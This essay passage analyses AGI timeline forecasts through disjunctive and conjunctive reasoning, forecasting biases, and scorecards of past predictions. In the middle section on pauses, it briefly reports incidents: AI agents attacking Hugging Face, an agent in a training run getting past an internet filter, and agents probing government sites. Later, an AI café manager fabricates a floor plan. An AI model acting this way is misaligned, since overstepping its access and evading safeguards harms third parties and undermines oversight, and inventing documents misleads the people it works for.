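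In the BabyLM Challenge, it is easy to try again and to measure the results. Entrants train language models on about as much text as a person learns from, far less than commercial models use. They reached the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, by changing the design slightly and going over the same text more times. Demski had expected this to be impossible, and he took it as evidence that language models' need for so much data was not a fundamental limit. Benson-Tilsen was unimpressed because GPT-2 was far weaker than the models of 2025. Neither result rules out a hidden cause behind the failures, but steady improvement on such tests would make one less likely.

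A clear test also lets readers see when someone's doubts are out of date. One commenter argued that language models' main weakness was agency, meaning the ability to pursue a goal through many steps in a changing situation. They noted that Claude had run a vending machine business worse than a high school student would, and said that a time horizon of 8 to 16 hours on realistic software tasks would change their mind. METR's estimate of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview appears to meet that standard. But METR's tasks are more self-contained than much real software work, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

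Benson-Tilsen described a different kind of obstacle. He thought AGI needed ideas that most researchers never have, a lucky one has once, and only a historic genius has several times. He did not think ten times as much spare time would produce them ten times as fast. He compared predicting short timelines to seeing carriages go from one horse to two, four and eight, and predicting that horses would soon pull a skyscraper. Vehicles did become far more powerful, but only after people invented several other technologies.

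Demski replied that fields differ. A programmer can often make an algorithm ten or a hundred times faster just by working on it. He thought the main obstacle in AI research had been the time it takes to turn ideas into working programs. A professor's plan for a complete artificial mind might take several generations of graduate students thirty years to build. Demski asked what would happen if AI coding tools cut that to a few weeks. Researchers could then try every neglected idea and learn from the results.

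This could make a large difference if one of the neglected ideas is good enough. If none is, the tools will mostly help researchers discard wrong ideas sooner. That might still lead someone to the right idea, but it is hard to estimate how long that would take from the speed of the tools.

By the end Demski had lowered his estimate for 2030 from about 50% to about 30%. He now thought superintelligence by then would require AI research assistants capable of major innovation, and that these would come either from one or two more big changes in training or from scaling alone before the money ran out around 2028. Benson-Tilsen's estimate was about 1% or lower. He accepted that laboratories would keep discovering things, but he still saw no evidence that they were close.

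### Adding alternatives to the steps

A forecaster's estimate can depend heavily on where they look for alternatives. Suppose a plan for building transformative AI has three steps, each with a 45% chance of success if the earlier ones succeed. If there is only one way to complete each step, the plan's chance of success is 0.45 × 0.45 × 0.45, or about 9%.

Suppose that there is a second, independent way to complete each step, also with a 45% chance of working. A step fails only if both ways fail, which has a probability of 0.55 × 0.55, or about 30%. Each step therefore has a 70% chance of success, and all three together have a 34% chance. That is almost four times the chance with one method per step, even though the estimate for each method is still 45%.

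| Available alternatives | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| One way to complete each step | 9% |
| Two separate plans, whose steps cannot be combined | 17% |
| Two ways to complete each step, in any combination | 34% |
| Three ways to complete each step, in any combination | 58% |

The 17% applies when a success in one plan is useless to the other. A better source of training text, for instance, would help language models but might do little for an algorithm that learned like a brain. When methods can be combined, a second way to complete each step raises the probability of success much more than a second complete plan does, because a failure at one step doesn't waste the successes at the others. But if the alternatives need the same missing idea, their failures are correlated and all these figures fall towards 9%.

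A forecaster can also make the opposite mistake and list alternatives without asking what each one requires. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out in its title that listing alternatives can push an estimate too high, just as listing required steps can push it too low. Ten required steps at 80% each give an overall probability of 11%, while ten independent routes at 20% each give 89%. None of these inputs looks extreme, so a reader might accept either list without noticing how much the format affected the result.

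Alternatives also matter more at some steps than at others. In the calculation for 2043, if another way to make AGI cheap raised the estimate for that step from 16% to 60%, the total would nearly quadruple. Removing all risk from pandemics would raise the total by only about a tenth.

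## Shared obstacles and the effect of long lists on judgement

A second way to complete a step helps only if it isn't blocked by the same obstacle as the first, and the same is true of whole routes. Three obstacles come up repeatedly in debates about timelines, and they affect some routes much more than others.

| Obstacle | Scaling | A new network design | A brain-like algorithm | Automated AI research |
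|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money or chips run short | Slows sharply | Slows if it needs the same data centres | Barely slows, if Byrnes is right about computation | Slows, because AI researchers run on chips too |
| Laboratories or governments slow AI down | Slows or stops | Slows at large laboratories | Can continue in small groups | Slows or stops |
| An idea about intelligence is missing | Falls short | Falls short unless the design supplies the idea | Has to wait until someone finds it | Falls short unless AI systems can find it |

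### Money, chips and deliberate pauses

A war that stopped chip production would hurt each route roughly in proportion to the computation it needs. So would the slower growth in computation that some forecasters expect from about 2030.

Investors who had lost money on language models might lose confidence in AI generally and refuse to fund any other kind, including kinds that need few chips. In 2023, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen gave a median date for AGI of about 2075. He said he would have put it later if such an "AI winter" had seemed more likely, but he thought language models should already be able to make a lot of money. Some work would go on even in a crash, since a professor with a salary and a few graphics cards does not depend on investors.

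The second obstacle arose in practice in 2026, when two leading laboratories paused some of their work. Axios reported that after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, August 2026). Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic, August 2026).

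OpenAI's next pause was broader. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) that on 20 September an agent in a training run got past an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI said it would pause other work in which its most capable models use tools, including training. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (September 2026) that the company would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

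This is a small example of a shared obstacle. Developers improve language models partly by training them to use tools, and AI systems need tools to do research. One decision therefore held back both scaling and automated research at OpenAI, though it did not stop a university group that was working on something else.

Pauses of a few weeks hardly change a forecast for 2035. If the three invented routes, with chances of 20%, 15% and 10%, are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 38.8%. Assuming constant hazard rates over the nine years from late 2026, stopping all three for a month lowers that chance to 38.5%, and stopping them for two years lowers it to about 32%. Stopping only scaling for two years lowers it to about 36%.

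A long halt would need competitors or governments to cooperate, and in September 2026 some important ones were unwilling. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026). The American president promised never to hold AI back, the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (September 2026). A serious enough accident might change their minds. But a law that limited only the largest training runs would not restrict approaches that need less compute, and might push researchers towards them.

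### A missing idea about intelligence

A missing idea could hold AI back for much longer than a pause would. In Benson-Tilsen's version of this, which he calls the "conceptual AGI" view, people will first make AGI by combining a set of significant ideas about intelligence, many of which have to come in order. His examples include search, probability distributions and gradient descent (adjusting a system in small steps that reduce its errors).

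Benson-Tilsen also believes, though not very strongly, that some ideas are still missing, which does not follow from the conceptual view alone. In 2023 he gave AGI a 3–10% chance of arriving in the next 10 to 15 years and a 40–45% chance in the 45 or so years after that. He stressed that these numbers were little more than guesses.

If Benson-Tilsen is right, routes that look different share an obstacle. Carl Shulman, who studies the future of AI, had argued that the yearly chance of AGI was unusually high because developers were increasing the computation they used about four times as fast as they had for most of the field's history. Nobody knows how much computation AGI needs, but developers were moving through the range of possible amounts quickly. Benson-Tilsen replied that this argument holds only if every necessary input is growing that fast. He thought original thinking about intelligence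 was growing much more slowly, because many new researchers work on variations of existing ideas, and extra people do little to speed up steps that must happen in sequence.

Evolving an intelligence on a computer might also require new ideas, even though natural evolution had none. Benson-Tilsen broadly agreed with Shulman that this approach would work with enough computation, but he expected early attempts to produce basically nothing. The simulated creatures would not get far beyond the abilities that programmers had built in. Researchers could simulate the world in more detail, but that takes more computation. A shortcut that saved computation might also remove something that natural evolution needed, and finding good shortcuts would require new ideas.

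Whole brain emulation is less exposed to this obstacle because it needs no deep theory of intelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out that some things succeed unless something blocks them, as when farmers breed better animals without understanding how their bodies work. Benson-Tilsen answered that breeders start with animals that evolution has already made very capable, whereas AI researchers tinker with circuits that training builds from scratch. If researchers were altering emulated human brains instead, he would expect AGI substantially sooner.

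Whether automated research would get around a missing idea depends on which parts of research AI can do. If AI speeds up coding but leaves people to find new ideas at their old pace, the gains will level off. If AI can find the ideas too, every route to transformative AI would benefit.

There are good reasons to doubt that the obstacle is large. One commenter pointed out that evolution solved the whole problem through an inefficient search, so the problem can contain only a limited number of hard parts. Language models suggest that people have already solved some of them. This limits how many ideas can be missing, but doesn't show how long they will take to find.

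Another commenter thought that some clever way to train models continuously might be enough, even with little new theory. Such a model might learn less from each example than a person does, but developers could make up for that with more computation. Benson-Tilsen took the need for so much data as a sign that the models also lack whatever lets people create new concepts. That inference is plausible but not strong, because a system can learn inefficiently and still become very capable.

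Benson-Tilsen also noticed that people gave him a wide variety of reasons for expecting AGI soon. AGI may really be likely soon for many separate reasons. The reasons could also all rest on one assumption, such as that AGI needs no new algorithms, in which case they deserve less weight than the same number of independent arguments. The variety may also reflect whom he talked to. He said they were an unrepresentative group, and they may have reached their conclusion some other way and found arguments for it afterwards.

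Vladimir Nesov's reply to Benson-Tilsen suggests how a forecaster might tell whether an idea is missing. When researchers have many new components to try, simple experiments can work even if nobody understands why. After a long period with no new components and many failed experiments, further blind trial and error is less likely to work. Nesov pointed out that these failures are not independent, so the estimated probability of AGI can start to fall once scaling stops producing new abilities or becomes too expensive, or once a year or two passes without a significant breakthrough.

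None of these had clearly happened by October 2026, so Nesov's test did not yet give a reason to lower the estimate.

### A list of catastrophes with a common premise

A well-known argument about AI catastrophe has the same weakness. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Nate Soares (posting as So8res, 2022) put the chance that AGI ruins the world within our lifetimes above 90%. He listed more than a dozen things that have to go right to prevent it, each of which gives a separate way to fail. For example, a leading laboratory needs enough time to make its system safe, researchers have to see every lethal problem in advance, and managers have to tell real solutions from fake ones.

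Steven Byrnes shares much of Soares's pessimism, but he argues in *Foom & Doom 2* that many items on Soares's list assume it is hard to give an AI the goals its designers want. If this were easy, a laboratory would need less time, its managers would not have to be as exceptional, and many of the ways to fail would become unlikely at the same time. Byrnes thinks the assumption is true, but says it makes the argument "less disjunctive than it might seem". He found the same assumption hidden in an earlier essay of his own.

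A reader called titotal pointed out that Soares also assumed, without listing it as a premise, that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. An assumption that every item needs is easy to leave out because it does not distinguish one item from another.

Soares had anticipated some of this. He accepted that his items were correlated, mainly because they all depend on how competent people are. He also accepted that a good enough technical solution might make up for badly run organisations, and said that the chance of survival could not fall below the chance that he was wrong about humanity's competence, however many problems he listed.

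A similar limit applies to the chance of transformative AI. If there is a 30% chance that something will block every route until after 2035, the chance that transformative AI arrives by 2035 cannot exceed 70%, even with a hundred routes on the list.

### Why people misjudge combined events

Experiments suggest that people have poor intuitions about combined events, which makes it harder to allow for shared obstacles. In *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel asked people to choose between gambles. The simplest gamble was on drawing a red marble from a bag in which half the marbles were red.

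A second gamble required drawing red seven times in a row, replacing the marble each time, from a bag in which 90% were red. The chance of winning is 0.9^7, or about 48%, yet most people preferred this gamble to the simple bet at 50%. A third required drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag in which only 10% were red. The chance of winning is 1 − 0.9^7, or about 52%, but here most people preferred the simple bet. Most people therefore chose the less likely event both times, because they overestimated the chance of a conjunction (seven reds in a row) and underestimated the chance of a disjunction (at least one red in seven tries).

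In 1974 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman explained both mistakes as anchoring, which means starting from a number at hand and adjusting it too little. They had given two groups of students five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from 1 to 8. The median answer was 2,250 in the group that saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and 512 in the group that saw the numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. The students seem to have multiplied the first few numbers and adjusted the result too little. On this account, people in the gambles similarly started from 90% or 10% and stayed too close to it.

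Tversky and Kahneman thought this would make people too optimistic about plans, which need many things to go right, and too relaxed about complex systems such as nuclear reactors, which can fail if any essential part does. If the same error affects forecasts about AI, a laboratory will tend to overestimate the chance that its own plan produces AGI, and an observer will tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of many laboratories succeeds.

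Draws from a bag have known probabilities and do not affect one another, unlike routes to AGI. In *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions*, Beyth-Marom (1981) tested both repeated and one-off events, some with causal links between them and some without. The results suggested that people use different strategies in different situations. The size of the error in the marble experiments is therefore a poor guide to its size in an AI forecast.

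### How a list changes the estimate

The gambles had known odds. When people also have to estimate the probability of each part, the way someone divides up the event affects the answer. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, studied this with diagrams of the reasons why a car might fail to start. The full diagram shown to one group of experienced mechanics had seven branches:

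- insufficient battery charge
- a defective starting system
- a defective ignition system
- a defective fuel system
- other engine problems
- mischief or vandalism
- all other problems

The mechanics imagined 100 cases in which a car would not start and estimated how many belonged to each branch of the diagram. Another group got a diagram with three of the main branches missing. The missing causes belonged under "all other problems", so the number of cases there should have risen by the number the first group assigned to those three branches. But people in these experiments were quite insensitive to what the diagram left out.

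Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people judged a branch more important when it appeared as two branches. Adding more detail to the diagram had only small effects. By analogy, listing "larger models" and "longer reasoning" as two routes may raise an estimate more than listing both under "scaling".

It is less clear why the "all other" branch stays too small. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations, which they called availability, ambiguity and credibility. If the problem is availability, meaning that unlisted causes don't come to mind easily, forecasters should think of their own routes and obstacles before they see anyone else's. If it is credibility, meaning that people trust whoever drew the diagram to have included everything important, they need a warning that the list may be incomplete.

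Tversky and Koehler proposed a more general account in *Support Theory* (1994). They argued that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. "Death due to an accident" covers the same deaths as "death due to traffic accident, drowning, electrocution, or any other accident", but the longer description generally seems more likely. Listing an event's components in this way, which Tversky and Koehler call unpacking, raises the event's judged probability, while unpacking the alternative lowers it.

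In their experiments, people's estimates for an event and its opposite added up to 100%. When people judged three or more parts of a possibility separately, their estimates tended to add up to more than the estimate for the whole. A forecaster who gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2035 and a 60% chance of no AGI by then may therefore look consistent while still being affected by how the two outcomes were described. To expose the problem, the forecaster has to list the ways AGI could fail to arrive by 2035 as well as estimate the overall chance that it won't.

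Tversky and Koehler found that the excess grows when the evidence fits several possibilities. For instance, a large jump in what language models can do fits both successful scaling and automated research. A forecaster might raise both estimates in full and forget that the same advance caused both increases.

Tversky and Kahneman described a related mistake. People tend to be more confident in a prediction when the pieces of evidence for it largely repeat one another, because they form a consistent picture, but independent pieces can make the prediction more accurate. Several routes that all depend on better language models could therefore seem more convincing together than several unrelated ones, although the unrelated ones are less likely to all fail together.

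Anchoring and unpacking push a disjunctive forecast in opposite directions. The forecaster in the earlier example gives three independent routes chances of 20%, 15% and 10%. If the forecaster guesses the total, anchoring will probably leave it below the correct 38.8%. But the three inputs may be too high, because the forecaster considered each route separately. Using the formula corrects the first error but not the second. Once the formula has been used, people's tendency to underestimate disjunctions is no reason to raise the answer further.

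A list of required steps reverses these effects. People tend to overestimate the chance that all the steps will succeed. But each step also describes a way for the plan to fail, and unpacking failure makes success seem less likely. If a sceptic multiplies the estimates for the individual steps, this removes the optimistic error but keeps the pessimistic one. Citing only the marble experiments in favour of early dates, or only the unpacking experiments in favour of late ones, is therefore misleading.

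### Checking a list of routes

As a first check, a forecaster can write beside each route what would most probably block it by the deadline. Suppose the forecaster gives each of six routes a 10% chance of succeeding by 2035: larger language models, longer reasoning, better synthetic data, automated AI research, a new network design and a brain-like algorithm. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 47%.

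But the first three would probably all fail if language models lacked something essential. Automated research would probably fail too, since language models would be doing it. The forecaster should therefore merge these four into one route and estimate its chance again. The chance that at least one of the four works is 10% if they always succeed or fail together, and 34% if they are independent. If the forecaster settles on 20%, and the other two routes remain independent at 10% each, the total falls from 47% to 35%. If the same missing idea would also block those two, the total should fall further.

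A forecaster needs to describe the ways of failing in as much detail as the ways of succeeding. One method is to imagine 100 possible futures and assign each to exactly one outcome. Counting futures may help because *Support Theory* reported that judgements of frequency showed less of the excess than judgements of probability. The invented forecast might look like this.

| Outcome by 2035 | Futures out of 100 |
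|---|---|
| Language models or automated research succeed first | 18 |
| A new network design succeeds first | 8 |
| A brain-like algorithm succeeds first | 7 |
| Something not on the list succeeds first | 2 |
| Money or chips run short | 15 |
| Laboratories or governments stop the work for long enough | 5 |
| A necessary idea is still missing | 25 |
| The methods would work, but developers need more time | 15 |
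| Something unforeseen prevents it | 5 |

Success gets 35 futures and failure gets 65. If the forecaster looks at the five ways of failing and thinks they should get 80, at least one of the earlier estimates has to change. The two rows for unlisted causes are also worth rechecking, because the experiments with cars suggest that both will be too small.

A group can measure how much a list affects its members' estimates by randomly splitting them into two halves. One half gets a detailed list of routes to success and a single entry for failure. The other gets a single entry for success and a detailed list of obstacles. If the first half gives success an average chance of 45% and the second gives it 25%, and the halves are large enough to rule out luck, the 20-point difference comes from the wording of the question.

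## How forecasts built on this reasoning have fared

Forecasts published years ago allow a check on disjunctive reasoning that does not depend on anyone's intuitions, because the wording of a question can change someone's estimate but not whether the event happens by a stated date. The check is incomplete because most of the forecast dates are still in the future.

### What can be scored

By October 2026, AI had not changed society as much as the industrial revolution did, and people still disagreed about whether any system was AGI. Early and late forecasts had both allowed for this outcome.

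| Forecast | Probability | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Demski (2025), superintelligence | about 30% | 2030 |
| Benson-Tilsen (2025), superintelligence | about 1% or lower | 2030 |
| Karnofsky (2016), transformative AI | at least 10% | 2036 |
| Davidson (2021), AGI, judged only from past effort | about 8% | 2036 |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), cheap AGI that can also do physical work | under 1% | 2043 |

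If superintelligence arrives by 2030, that will be much stronger evidence for Demski's forecast over Benson-Tilsen's than its absence would be for the reverse. Demski gave arrival by then a 30% chance and Benson-Tilsen gave it 1%, a ratio of 30. They gave the opposite outcome 70% and 99%, a ratio of only 1.4. A forecaster who gives an early date a modest chance therefore loses little if the date passes. This is fair, since events given a 30% chance should fail to happen 70% of the time, but it makes one missed date weak evidence about how well the forecaster reasoned.

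Some of the arguments can never be scored. Kokotajlo's 90% applied to a hypothetical world in which computers had become a trillion times faster in 2016. Qureshi called transformative AI by 2035 plausible but gave no probability, so neither outcome would prove her wrong.

Until the dates arrive, we can check only whether forecasters were right about intermediate milestones, such as what AI systems could do by 2025 and how much computation developers would have, and which of the proposed routes produced the progress. A forecaster can do well on one and badly on the other.

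Older AI forecasts have a poor record. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected decades of predictions in a 2012 study, *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To*. The most common prediction put AI 15 to 25 years away. Experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts, and like earlier predictions that had already failed. Karnofsky's twenty-year window from 2016 falls within the same range, but he gave AI only a 10% or greater chance of arriving in that window and did not expect it to.

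### Biological Anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report put the median date for transformative AI at around 2050. Six years later, Scott Alexander reviewed the report in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* on Astral Codex Ten and judged that date about twenty years too late. He was comparing it with current forecasts, which mostly range from the late 2020s to the 2040s, so he could still turn out to be wrong when transformative AI arrives.

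Cotra also shortened her median forecast, to 2040, in 2022. According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), she now expects "AI research parity" in early 2030, the point when a company would lose less by firing all its human AI researchers than by going back to the AI of 2020.

Cotra's assumptions about inputs are easier to check than the date she forecast for transformative AI. Her model tracked effective computation, which is the amount of computation available multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it. In 2025 John Crox compared the assumptions in her model, and in Davidson's 2023 update of it, with data from Epoch AI. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective computation to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. They were close on how much companies would spend and how fast computing would get cheaper, but they did not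 account for companies training models for longer. Their biggest error was about algorithms, which they expected to become 30% more efficient each year, when the actual figure was about 200%.

To see how much this matters, suppose transformative AI needs a trillion times the effective computation of GPT-3, and growth never slows. Her model was more complicated than this calculation, but the comparison between rows should still be roughly right.

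| Assumption | Growth per year | Years to grow a trillionfold |
|---|---|---|
| What Cotra and Davidson expected | 3.6-fold | 22 |
| Corrected for hardware and spending only | 4.7-fold | 18 |
| Corrected for algorithms only | 8.3-fold | 13 |
| Corrected for both | 10.7-fold | 12 |

When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model, which also includes recursive improvement, its median moved from 2043 to 2030.

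Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study of how much computation image-recognition networks needed to match AlexNet, a famous network from 2012. By 2019 they needed 44 times less, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months, equivalent to a 68% gain in efficiency each year. Cotra then lowered the rate because researchers can work directly on a simple benchmark but not on a transformative task that no one has yet managed. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, so she had adjusted in the wrong direction. She had warned readers that she had done "very little research" on this part of the model.

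Her six estimates of the computation required did not protect her from this mistake. Alexander points out that keeping only the estimate for a brain-sized network that gets feedback after hours or days would barely change the result. Algorithmic progress brings all six requirements within reach sooner, just as a shared obstacle would delay them all, so an error about that progress shifts all six in the same direction.

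Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, had criticised the model for using single values where it should have used ranges, which made it overconfident. The model gave transformative AI less than a 10% chance of arriving by the median date in a typical forecast today. Using a wide range for algorithmic progress would have raised that probability.

### Yudkowsky's disjunction

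Eliezer Yudkowsky criticized Cotra's report soon after it appeared. He expected a paradigm change to make her calculations irrelevant. He also argued that if the current paradigm would not produce transformative AI until the 2050s, people working hard on alternatives would probably find a better one first.

Alexander reads Yudkowsky's reasoning as a disjunction in which timelines would be shorter than Cotra thought, either because deep learning succeeded quickly or because someone invented a new paradigm in the meantime. He thinks deep learning has succeeded quickly and no one has invented a new paradigm, and he calls the reasoning "basically on the mark".

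Yudkowsky was right about the direction of Cotra's error, if current forecasts are any guide, but his reasoning deserves less credit than that suggests. The argument he added to hers was about new paradigms, whereas the correction came from changing a number already in her model, the rate of algorithmic progress. Someone who had put that rate at 200% a year without considering new paradigms would have reached a better date than Cotra's. The new-paradigm half of the disjunction remains untested because it concerns what would have happened if deep learning had been slow.

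Yudkowsky denies that he made a forecast. He says his message was that nobody knew, and that he called Cotra's timelines too long only because people insisted he say which way they were wrong. A critic replied that he had implied much more. Yudkowsky had bet the economist Bryan Caplan that the world would end before 2030, and had suggested that children already born might not live to see kindergarten. The critic took this to mean a median of 2028 to 2030 for AI that could destroy humanity. The critic said that Yudkowsky's implied forecast would do worse than Cotra's explicit one if such AI came after 2037, which the critic thought about as likely as not. What Yudkowsky wrote doesn't settle the argument, which is a good reason for forecasters to publish numbers.

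### A bet, and a slump that did not come

In April 2022 the forecaster Matthew Barnett publicly offered to bet against people with short timelines. By the end of that year he had changed his mind and explained why in *Updating my AI timelines*. He later conceded the bet early.

Barnett had thought language models would struggle with long chains of reasoning, where one mistake can ruin everything that follows. ChatGPT convinced him that this was no harder than other things they were learning to do, such as following a plot. He thought he had underestimated GPT-3 because he was bad at writing prompts for it, and he did not think ChatGPT had brought major new abilities. A model he had built earlier had forecast human-level language models by 2030, and he decided that he should perhaps have trusted it over his intuition.

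His new model gave a median of 2037 for transformative AI, which he defined roughly as AI that makes the world economy grow by more than 30% in a year. His overall median was 2047, which allowed for regulation, unrelated catastrophes, and a 15% chance that he and others were fundamentally wrong about the subject. Anyone scoring his forecast will have to choose between the two dates. He also said his AGI timeline might be much shorter, because a system could be very capable, and dangerous, well before the economy grew that fast.

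Barnett also shortened his timelines partly because nearly everyone else was shortening theirs, though he allowed for a bandwagon effect. This was reasonable, but a later forecaster who cites Barnett's change of mind as further evidence would be counting some of the same opinions twice.

Another argument for long timelines circulated between about 2018 and 2021, according to one participant's later recollection. OpenAI had reported in 2018 that the computation used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months. At that rate, a single run would cost around a trillion dollars by 2025, which nobody would pay, so either AGI would arrive by then or the field would enter a slump.

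Neither happened. The computation used in training had been doubling about every 6 to 10 months, not every 3.4. Over seven years, the slower rate multiplies computation by between about 340 and 16,000, while the faster rate multiplies it by about 27 million. Developers could therefore keep scaling well past 2025. They also gained more from each increase in computation than the first published scaling laws had implied.

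The argument had the form "A or B", and it failed because it left out a third possibility, that growth would be slower but still fast enough to matter. Forecasts of a slump around 2030 have the same structure and could fail in the same way if costs rise more slowly than expected or each dollar buys more progress.

### Kokotajlo's two scenarios

Detailed scenarios are easier to grade because they contain many claims with early dates. Daniel Kokotajlo published one in 2021 that ran to 2026, and in late 2022 he defended it against a sceptic in the comments under Barnett's post. Their clearest disagreement was about when an AI system would be able to order a USB stick online. Kokotajlo expected this by 2024. The sceptic thought AI would be bad at acting on its own, and that attempts to use it for real tasks would still be failing in much the same way in 2026.

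In July 2025, OpenAI released an agent that could shop and book travel, but few people used it. Kokotajlo's forecast seems to have been about a year early. The sceptic was more seriously wrong, at least about programming. In the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) described tens of thousands of programmers discovering in December 2025 that they could leave an AI agent to do a substantial project alone. Kokotajlo had expected AI propaganda to affect the public within a few years, but he conceded during the exchange that society changes more slowly.

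His second scenario, AI 2027, appeared in April 2025 and follows one route, in which scaled-up language models learn to automate AI research. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its own forecasts in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), which compares the actual and predicted pace of change for each quantity forecast, such as a benchmark score or a company's revenue. Overall, progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace.

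That figure depends on the method of averaging. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* gives 58–66% when the predictions are averaged by category, but a mean of 75% and a median of 84% when every prediction counts equally. The authors preferred the lower figures because seven of the fifteen predictions were about computation, and they did not want that category to dominate.

The qualitative predictions did better. AI agents were impressive in demonstrations and unreliable in practice, as the scenario had described, and coding agents began to change how programmers worked. The authors had expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but its lead was at most two months.

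By August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that progress was running at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, with a central figure of about 75%. This does not necessarily mean that progress had sped up, because the project had dropped some of the older predictions and changed how it measured others. If the 75% pace continued, an AI company would reach the "automated coder" milestone, at which it would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code, in mid-2027. The scenario also predicted that China's government would merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which had apparently not happened. The largest numerical error was in predicting how important the public would consider AI, which hardly changed in the chosen survey.

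The authors are grading their own work and chose what to measure. Still, many readers dismissed the scenario as absurdly fast, and it has turned out to be too fast by only perhaps a quarter or a third. Getting 2025 roughly right is limited evidence for the scenario's claims about 2027, because the early part mostly extended existing trends, while the later part depends on several things that have never happened before.

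Eli Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing. By the time they published, they expected a superhuman coder about a year and a half later than in the story, according to 80,000 Hours (2026). The group's model gave December 2028, but Lifland's own median was 2030 because he had added time for mistakes and omissions in the model. He now thinks 2030 looks more accurate.

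Forecasters have been better at predicting AI capabilities than revenue. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analysed a survey of predictions made at the start of that year. 80,000 Hours reports that on average forecasters were about right on measures of what AI could do. But they expected the combined annual revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30 billion.

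### Sceptics and enthusiasts on the same standard

The sceptic who argued with Byrnes in October 2025 put the chance of AGI by 2032 well below 0.1%. That forecast has not resolved, but several of the claims supporting it were about the present or the near future. The sceptic did not expect AI to improve rapidly at multi-step computer tasks, because developers had little data to train it on, but coding agents improved sharply within two months. The sceptic also thought language models were mostly an economic disappointment. By May 2026, Anthropic's revenue alone was running at $47 billion a year, according to Wiblin.

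Another of the sceptic's arguments used ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that people can almost always solve. The best AI systems scored under 30%, so a strict Turing test that included the puzzles would expose any language model. That was true when the sceptic wrote it, but AI performance on an earlier version, ARC-AGI-1, became much cheaper within a year. In late 2024 OpenAI passed that version only by spending about $4,500 on computation for each question, and a year later it matched that performance for $11, according to 80,000 Hours. The two versions are different tests, but poor or costly performance on puzzles is a weak basis for predicting what language models will be unable to do a year later.

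Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI risk, made a more careful pessimistic forecast in early 2025. He expected reinforcement learning to make language models reliable tools for certain kinds of tasks. He did not expect these gains to carry over to work where success is hard to check, and he thought this line of research would level off short of AGI.

Much of the evidence so far fits his view. AI systems have become excellent at programming, where a computer can test the result, but they are still poor at running a business. An AI managing a café in Stockholm found an electricity supplier and hired two baristas. It also made up a floor plan for its outdoor seating application and ordered 120 eggs for a café with no means of cooking them. In two months the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. Wiblin notes that AI is also improving at messy work, and that nobody has a good way to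 measure whether the gap between messy and clean tasks is closing.

Ruthenis also thought that language models had gained no fundamental new ability since GPT-3.5 in 2022. This became harder to defend in May 2026, when OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. The proof combined ideas already in the mathematical literature, so he could call it a more sophisticated use of an old ability. But if every new result can be described that way, the claim predicts very little.

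He expected someone to find the missing idea for AGI in the 2030s, perhaps a small change to the design of language models, and expected disaster within a year of that. His forecast is an example of doubting that scaling will lead to AGI while still expecting another route to succeed fairly soon. His doubts about scaling have a mixed record, and his prediction about another route is untested.

Enthusiasts have also gotten dates wrong. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, but hospitals still employ radiologists. In March 2025, Dario Amodei expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months. More than a year later, Anthropic said that Claude wrote about 80% of the company's own code. Amodei had correctly predicted the direction of programming, but his timing was far too early, even for his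 own company.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in a 2024 essay series that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. In *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard*, a reader left that claim open with 18 months to go, because nobody had yet shown AI doing research alone from start to finish. Aschenbrenner also expected secret algorithms to give American companies a lasting lead. The reader marked this wrong, since the best Chinese models were only about three to six months behind.

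The typical error of forecasters who expect AGI early has been to predict real-world use too soon, while sceptics have more often mistaken a current weakness for a lasting one. Neither error establishes when AGI will arrive, but sceptics have clearly done worse since 2022 at predicting, a year or two ahead, what language models can do on well-defined tasks.

### Forecasts that moved both ways

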